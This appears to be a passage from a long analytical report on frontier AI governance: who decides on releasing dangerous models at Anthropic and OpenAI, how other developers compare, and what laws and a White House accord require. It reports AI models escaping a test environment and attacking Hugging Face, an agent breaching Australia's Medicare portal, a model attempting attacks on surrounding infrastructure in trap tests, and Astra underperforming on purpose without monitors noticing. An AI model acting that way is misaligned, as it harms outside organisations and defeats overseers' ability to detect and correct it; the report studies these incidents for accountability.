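The Trust does not fully control its board majority. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three of the seven directors outright. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes for those seats. The Trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

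Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. It did not use this power on the August report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it should at least do so next time.

### Checks on the officer

Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it by name or anonymously, and they do not have to go to the officer. At least one of the other recipients must be an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

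Anthropic must investigate each report, keep a record of it and protect the person who made it from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and may choose to tell the public. In early 2026 it also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might break the policy, which could catch problems before anyone is willing to make an accusation (Anthropic, 2026).

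At least 200 employees must see each Risk Report in full. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see it, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Two hundred is still a lot of readers, and any of them could object if the public version left out something important.

About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the company's decisions were right.

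### A weaker commitment to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated that promise. The company would have to stop if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready.

Version 2, published in October 2024, kept the promise but changed how the company would judge whether a model was dangerous. Staff would make a broader case that the model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong,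 objected that the decision now depended on the personal judgement of Amodei and Kaplan.

Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise. The policy now has a list of things that Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. For its most capable models, it commits to delay in only two situations:

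- It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are not yet as good as theirs.

In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. Because AI companies keep many of their models and safeguards private, the commitment may never require Anthropic to act.

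Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive similarly told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

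The company has replaced the promise with public goals, and it grades itself on them. One goal was to outperform the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

Critics are not satisfied with goals. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. He does credit the company with announcing the change openly. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, also included the loss of the pause commitment among several criticisms of the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of decisions in which Anthropic had given something up, including delaying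 its Mythos model and supporting export controls.

The change makes Anthropic's executives harder to hold to account, though the company may well be right that stopping alone would achieve little. Outsiders could once ask whether the safeguards were ready before training continued, but now they have to ask whether two executives made a reasonable judgement, often without seeing all the evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back, and Version 3 relies almost entirely on Anthropic being willing.

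### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI help seems to have doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If training normally became nine times more effective each year, it would have to become 81 times more effective (9 × 9) in one year.

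In August Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of the report and published its assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

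On 9 November, Anthropic published safety documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

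The decision could affect how much outside scrutiny the company gets. The policy requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model over this threshold. Anthropic says its expectations met the threshold but its newest released model did not, so it is unclear whether the next report will need a review. The officer must interpret the rule.

Outside reviews also have limits. In a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word for its conclusions.

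### Has the process stopped anything?

There seems to be no public case of the officer refusing to approve a model. The delay of Mythos is the best-known example of restraint, but it is weak evidence that the process works. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) describes how Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The policy has no threshold for hacking, so it did not require this decision, though the same executives may have made it.

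The policy has had a clearer effect on safeguards. Anthropic counts its stronger protections against biological misuse among the policy's successes. The policy has also affected what the company discloses. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that the model had crossed it, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its developers' work.

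In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had been run without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The August 2026 report revealed a larger failure, which The Next Web covered under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The reporting process brought this gap to light, but the company's other controls had not prevented it.

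### An officer in two lines at once

Anthropic's officer does the work of both the first and the second of the three lines.

The officer has real authority because they can refuse to approve a model, not merely object to it. So far the officer has also been a co-founder who understands the technology. The seven co-founders will together control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters, so Amodei could not easily push one of them aside.

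The drawback is that nobody of similar rank has the job of disagreeing with the officer. McCandlish and Kaplan held jobs that Schuett puts at the top of the first line. The European code's condition for monitoring risk rules out anyone who also runs research, so a chief science officer would probably struggle to meet it. After approving a launch, the officer must also oversee whether it complied with the policy and deal with any complaints about it, and even an honest person could miss a mistake in their own reasoning.

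The other checks do not solve this problem. Staff can report a breach, but an overly optimistic risk assessment may not be one. Internal critics can put their objections in writing, but they have no vote.

Many of the people involved are also close to one another. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was working on the policy and reporting to Kaplan. He later argued for the changes in version 3. Daniela Amodei is the chief executive's sister and chairs the board. These ties don't show that anyone acted badly, but people find it harder to challenge friends and relatives.

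Anthropic could keep the officer's veto and add a separate chief risk officer who reports to the board, the reporting line that looked best in the study of American banks. The board already has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Directors with other commitments need someone inside the company whose job is to report bad news to them.

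### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who is named?** One executive, who shares the main decisions with the chief executive. If a launch goes wrong, each could point to the other.
2. **To whom do they report?** The policy does not specify a superior. The officer and the chief executive inform the board and the Trust together, and the officer has no stated right to see the board alone.
3. **What can they stop?** Development as well as deployment, which is broader than a veto over launches.
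4. **Who can remove them?** The policy sets no term and does not give anyone this power, so it presumably lies with the chief executive or the board. The board can also rewrite the job after consulting the Trust.
5. **What happens to them if they fail?** The policy sets no fine, ban or loss of pay. The board would hear of a serious breach and could decide what to do about it. But an officer who followed every step and badly misjudged a danger would still pass the yearly outside review.

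## OpenAI: an advisory group, a chief executive who decides and a board committee

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive accepts or rejects it, and a committee of directors can step in. This separates advice from decisions, whereas Anthropic's designated officer both judges the risk and shares the decision with the chief executive. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to the textbook division of labour, but it leaves the final choice to one person. In August and September 2026, soon after its AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, OpenAI had to use this arrangement for Astra, its most dangerous model so far.

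### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It reaches the Critical threshold when it could create a new kind of threat with no real precedent.

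A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so the guideline is to halt further development until it does.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper investigation, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release.

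The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decisions.

### How independent the advisers are

Altman or his delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". An adviser who objects too often could therefore lose their seat, or the leadership could go ahead anyway.

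The advisory group itself approves the company's descriptions of how each kind of harm might come about and rules on whether doubtful cases fall under the framework. Leaving the final decision to someone else also avoids the conflict of interest that worries Campos and colleagues. But the group has no stated right to take its concerns to the board without going through the chief executive. In the small study of American banks, that kind of reporting line was associated with the worst results.

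Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information, so some might notice if the leadership overruled the group. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but does not specifically promise to tell the public about a disagreement.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a decision when an argument of this kind plays a major role in it, but OpenAI treats such a decision like any other, so the chief executive makes it.

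*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. The critic's main complaint is that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever decides.

### The 2026 governance framework and the unfinished rewrite

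In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws on frontier AI. Its section on responsibility names companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for European purposes. The section refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, so the chief executive still has the final say.

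The newer document also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the older one sets the threshold at thousands of deaths. A risk could therefore be covered by the law without counting as severe in the process that Altman oversees.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the older document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version yet. It still used the 2025 thresholds when it released Astra in September, and the newest posts on its *Safety* page in early November were about other things, such as a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

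The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

### The head of preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not mention the company's head of preparedness, although the title suggests an executive who answers for catastrophic risk. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group works with the leader of the safety organisation, and the head of preparedness has no vote or veto. The 2026 document lists the post, alongside a separate head of safety systems, only among the people who may propose changes to that document.

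The post has also changed hands often. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the preparedness team in October 2023, and OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and had left the role by about April 2025. OpenAI advertised for a successor in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

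The company therefore seems to have had no permanent head of preparedness for about ten months, longer than Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer. In June 2025, during this gap, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The advisory group could still work, which suggests that the process did not depend on the post being filled.

A dispute arose in August 2026 over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had done so at the end of July and handed the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risk and hacking. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said the research leaders for the three kinds of ability all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

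Both sides agree that each subject now has its own owner. This could make accountability clearer, since the person in charge of hacking risk can't assume that a general preparedness team is handling it. It could also mean that nobody below Jain sees how the risks combine. OpenAI had not previously named Jain as the executive this work reported to, and the spokesperson did not mention a head of preparedness in the statement. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Scandinaro or Jain would answer for a failure.

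### The Safety and Security Committee

The board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) listed four members: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. According to OpenAI, Altman was still a member when Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August.

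Altman left the committee in September 2024 and Kolter became its chair. OpenAI said at the time that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general, who had reviewed the restructuring, recorded that the committee could halt a release even when the model met the company's own risk thresholds. On paper, this power is stronger than any the Safety Advisory Group has.

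The committee's distance from the business should make it more independent but may also leave it less well informed. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee, and would have the same observer role at the company. Until 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He also advises the US government centre that tests AI models. He has promised to stay out of its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations.

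Christiano is unusually critical of the AI industry for a board appointee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 15 per cent within three years, and thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make that risk acceptable. He writes that he is not endorsing the company's practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The statement appeared on 9 September, six days after OpenAI released Astra.

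### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and an unreleased model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model.

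The Preparedness Framework was a poor fit for this kind of failure. The Safety Advisory Group mainly reviews models that OpenAI is about to deploy, but this failure happened during a test. The framework did require security controls during development for a model with High hacking ability, and OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 Sol as one. OpenAI later said its normal product safeguards would probably have prevented the attack. If so, the important decision was to run the test without those safeguards in an environment the models could escape from.

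OpenAI does not seem to have said who made that decision or whether anyone faced consequences for it. Under Britain's banking regime, a regulator could have looked up who was in charge of the test environment and asked what that person had done to secure it. OpenAI's framework makes only the chief executive or his delegate responsible for resourcing the safeguards.

### Astra, from the first warning to release

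OpenAI responded to the breach by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Astra had not taken part in the attack, but it was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a goal. The company announced the finding the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and new monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to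 delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and error) and many research projects on Astra and hacking were still on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their work to meet the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

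OpenAI formally designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) also declares the model's safeguards good enough for release. Astra had broken into a browser after 29 hours, supervised by experts who gave it no guidance. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

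Irregular, an outside security company that tested Astra, found that it solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could probably have used that result to argue that Astra fell short of Critical, so it deserves some credit for choosing the stricter label.

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Everyone else got a version that refused more requests and had monitors that could interrupt it.

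Somebody had to decide that Astra's remaining risks were acceptable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules. When the company set traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding infrastructure, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor, and that when testers told it to do badly in a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI's fuller *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

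### Who made the Astra decisions

According to the system card for the release, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, "leadership" means Altman or a delegate, but OpenAI did not say which. It also did not publish the recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group had reservations or attached conditions.

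There is less evidence of who made the earlier decisions. OpenAI's posts use "we" when describing the finding on 6 August, the pauses, the restart on 28 August and the formal designation. Under the framework, the advisory group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it probably made or endorsed the first finding and the designation. The leadership presumably decided on the pauses and the restart. Glaese explained the pause to reporters, but that doesn't show who made the decision.

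OpenAI's three posts on Astra do not mention the Safety and Security Committee, and the system card attributes the release decision only to the advisory group and the leadership. There is no public evidence of whether the committee questioned executives closely, received a briefing and raised no objection, or even insisted on some of the delay.

OpenAI could have fixed this with one sentence giving the date of the committee's review and the name of the executive who approved the release. Neither detail would have been useful to a hacker or a rival.

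### Who should have told Australia?

In an earlier break-in, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

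Under OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, staff assess and investigate incidents, and the company then decides whether a law requires it to tell the authorities or whether contacting someone would be advisable anyway. The framework does not name an executive who must make that decision or carry it out. It assigns legal responsibility for California and the European Union, but not for Australia.

Several people could have been expected to act. The general counsel would know about legal duties, the chief information security officer about break-ins, and the head of safety about misbehaving agents. No one was assigned to make the call, so each could reasonably have thought it was someone else's job. The chief executive was answerable by default, because everyone else who might have made the call works for him.

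How badly OpenAI failed depends partly on when it discovered the breach. If it found out only in September, the main failure was in monitoring, as it was when OpenAI took a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face. If it knew in June or July, either someone decided not to tell the government or no one made a decision about it. In both cases the contrast with Astra is awkward, because OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about that model in August, when it had not yet harmed anyone.

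Bank regulators treat this kind of silence as a personal failing. The British regulator fined the chief executive of Wise for not disclosing his own tax penalty, a much smaller matter than a break-in at a government health service.

### Did the process work?

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI's tests found the danger before release, and the company announced it within a day. It then delayed a valuable product by some weeks and held back its largest training run. It also accepted a computing overhead of about 20 per cent for the new monitoring, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks. Only six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its broader promise to pause.

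But the framework may have had less to do with OpenAI's caution than the attack on Hugging Face did. The two-week training pause came after the attack but before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI said that the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not just a reaction. Still, after accidentally attacking another company, it had strong reasons to be careful, whatever its policy required.

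OpenAI also seems to have interpreted its own guideline loosely. The guideline for a Critical model was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work that failed its new security rules, and it restarted the large training run four days before it declared Astra Critical. This is consistent with the guideline if OpenAI had written a Critical standard by then. It may have done so internally, but the published framework details security controls only for High models. Outsiders cannot check whether Astra met the standard or whether OpenAI chose a standard that Astra could meet.

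The outside checks were rushed as well. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did not finish testing how well people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. The framework did not require OpenAI to wait for those tests.

The caution over Astra depended on Altman, or someone he chose, being willing to accept the drawbacks. Nothing in the public record suggests that he overruled his advisers, and he may have followed their advice at every step. But when one person appoints the advisers and makes the decision, the process can only be as cautious as that person. We would learn much more from a case in which the group said no and the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

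The board is supposed to deal with such a case, but its record gives some reason to doubt that it would. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Today's committee has clearer powers and could block a release, which should be easier than dismissing a chief executive. But its members would know what happened to those directors, which might make them reluctant to confront him.

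### The five questions for each body

OpenAI spreads the work over three bodies, so the answers differ for each.

| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | A group with a rotating chair; the framework names no members | Sam Altman, but OpenAI does not say when he delegates | A group of Foundation directors chaired by Zico Kolter |
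| To whom do they report? | The chief executive | The company's board | The Foundation's board |
| What can they stop? | Nothing; it recommends | Development and release | A release |
| Who can remove them? | The chief executive, who appoints the members each year | The company's board | Presumably the Foundation's board |
| What happens if they fail? | No stated penalty, though members may not be reappointed | No stated penalty, though the board could dismiss him | No stated penalty |

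## Other AI companies, and what laws and the White House accord require

Most AI developers have published less than Anthropic and OpenAI about who decides whether to go ahead with a dangerous model, and the law does not require them to disclose much more. The European Union's code of practice calls for a role like a chief risk officer, while California and New York require companies only to describe their own arrangements. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House promising internal safety teams, outside auditors and board committees, but it does not make any executive answerable and carries no penalties.

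### Twelve frameworks compared

The widest comparison so far comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, all twelve had promised to publish a framework. Six other companies, including Mistral AI of France, had made the same promise but had not kept it.

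The researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for a total of 780 scores. A company scored zero on a subject it did not mention and up to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

One of the study's four parts covered risk governance: who owns a risk, who challenges the decision-makers, who audits them and what the board does. The median score was 20 per cent, and Anthropic scored highest with 49. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would score 75 per cent, and the gap between that and the median was the largest in the study. In the part on risk analysis, such a company would score only 28 per cent.

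Stelling and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the difference. Nobody yet has good methods for estimating catastrophic risks from AI, so developers have little to copy. Banks and nuclear plants have long known how to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor, but most AI developers have not followed them.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Two got 25 per cent for partial equivalents. Anthropic got 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, though the researchers could not tell whether that person is supposed to make decisions or to challenge them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

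### Microsoft, G42, Cohere and Google DeepMind

Microsoft manages AI risks through its existing management structure. It gives designated senior executives authority over the risks, which earned it the best score for risk ownership. Its regular internal auditors cover the framework, but it is unclear whether they examine a model's dangers or only check that staff followed the procedure. The framework includes no separate risk officer or management committee for frontier AI.

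G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, relies on a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. Despite the board's name, its members are managers, not company directors. They receive test results at least every six months, and an outside auditor checks each year whether the company has complied with its framework. None of their titles suggests that they run research, which is a strength. SaferAI gave G42 38 per cent for governance, second to Anthropic, but it had helped to write G42's framework and so was partly grading its own work.

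At Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. Anthropic also gave this job to its chief science officer, but it set up other checks on him, such as a trust with no financial stake in the company. Cohere's framework has few such checks, and its governance score of 7 per cent was the lowest. The company might answer that its models are less dangerous than those of the leading developers and need fewer checks.

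Google DeepMind can't make that argument, and it scored only 11 per cent. The second version of its framework named three internal councils that would review decisions. The third version, published in September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet, but readers of the framework can no longer tell who decides. The same revision allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its risks with those of rivals' models.

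These scores go out of date quickly. The researchers graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. Google has since signed the White House accord, but signing alone would not change its score because the study counts only what is in a company's framework. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere have not signed the accord.

A more basic limit is that the study grades companies' documents, not their conduct. The researchers give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released Grok 4 without the usual safety document despite having committed to share its test results. The scores would be too low for a secretive company with careful staff and too high for one with a fine document that nobody reads. The criteria also reward having a process, whether or not it is any good. Silicon Valley Bank might have done quite well on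 a test like this, because it had a board, auditors and, until its last year, a chief risk officer.

### The European code asks for a function

A governance rule can require a company to name an individual whom a regulator could question or punish. A less strict rule can require only that somebody perform a function, and the least strict only that the company describe a process.

The European code requires companies to have a risk function. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, and the European Commission accepts the code's safety chapter as a way to comply. Companies may also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act applies to Meta and xAI whether or not they sign the code. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign and xAI had signed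 only the safety chapter, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires each company to allocate responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, and suggests who should do each job. A company that follows the suggestions is presumed to comply, but it may use a different arrangement.

Of all the roles in these rules, the suggested monitor is the closest to a chief risk officer. At least one member of the company's top management, from outside research and product development, does the job, which includes conducting the risk assessments. The rule is looser for small companies.

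The board must also make sure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk officer who has to borrow computers from the research department can test a model only when that department agrees. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond what the industry does now.

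The executive who owns a risk also manages the response to incidents. The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. These rules would have applied if OpenAI's agent had broken into a European health portal instead of Australia's and the breach had counted as serious. If OpenAI had known about the breach in June, waiting until September to report it would have broken the code. A regulator would also have known which executive was responsible for responding.

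The penalties apply to companies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act sets no fine for the executive who monitors the risk. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

### California and New York ask for a process

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the company chooses those practices. A developer could comply by appointing a powerful officer or by listing some meetings. When OpenAI explained who was responsible for complying with the law, it named a subsidiary.

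One provision does affect company leaders individually. Large developers must let staff report dangers anonymously and pass those reports to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive would then struggle to claim ignorance, the defence that worked for the chief executive of HealthSouth. But the law does not personally penalise executives who know about a danger and do nothing.

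Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Even for the smallest company covered by the rule, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "consider" something is hard to break. xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places in its framework in August 2025, but this was before the governor signed SB 53, so the law was probably not the main reason.

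California came close to adopting a stricter rule. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, much as finance chiefs sign accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley. Legislators removed the threat of perjury charges for a false statement, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Much the same happened in New York. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, required each large developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, and the amended act appears to require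 a process instead of designated staff. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's act puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. That department already requires the chief executive and the head of information security at many financial firms to sign a yearly statement on cybersecurity, so it would know how to run a similar rule for AI developers if the legislature asked for one.

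Congress has not passed a comparable law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing advanced models without taking part in a federal testing programme, but again the company would pay, rather than its executives. No federal bill that puts duties on named executives of AI companies seems to have come close to passing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September 2026 President Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

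### The White House accord

The administration turned to a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it.

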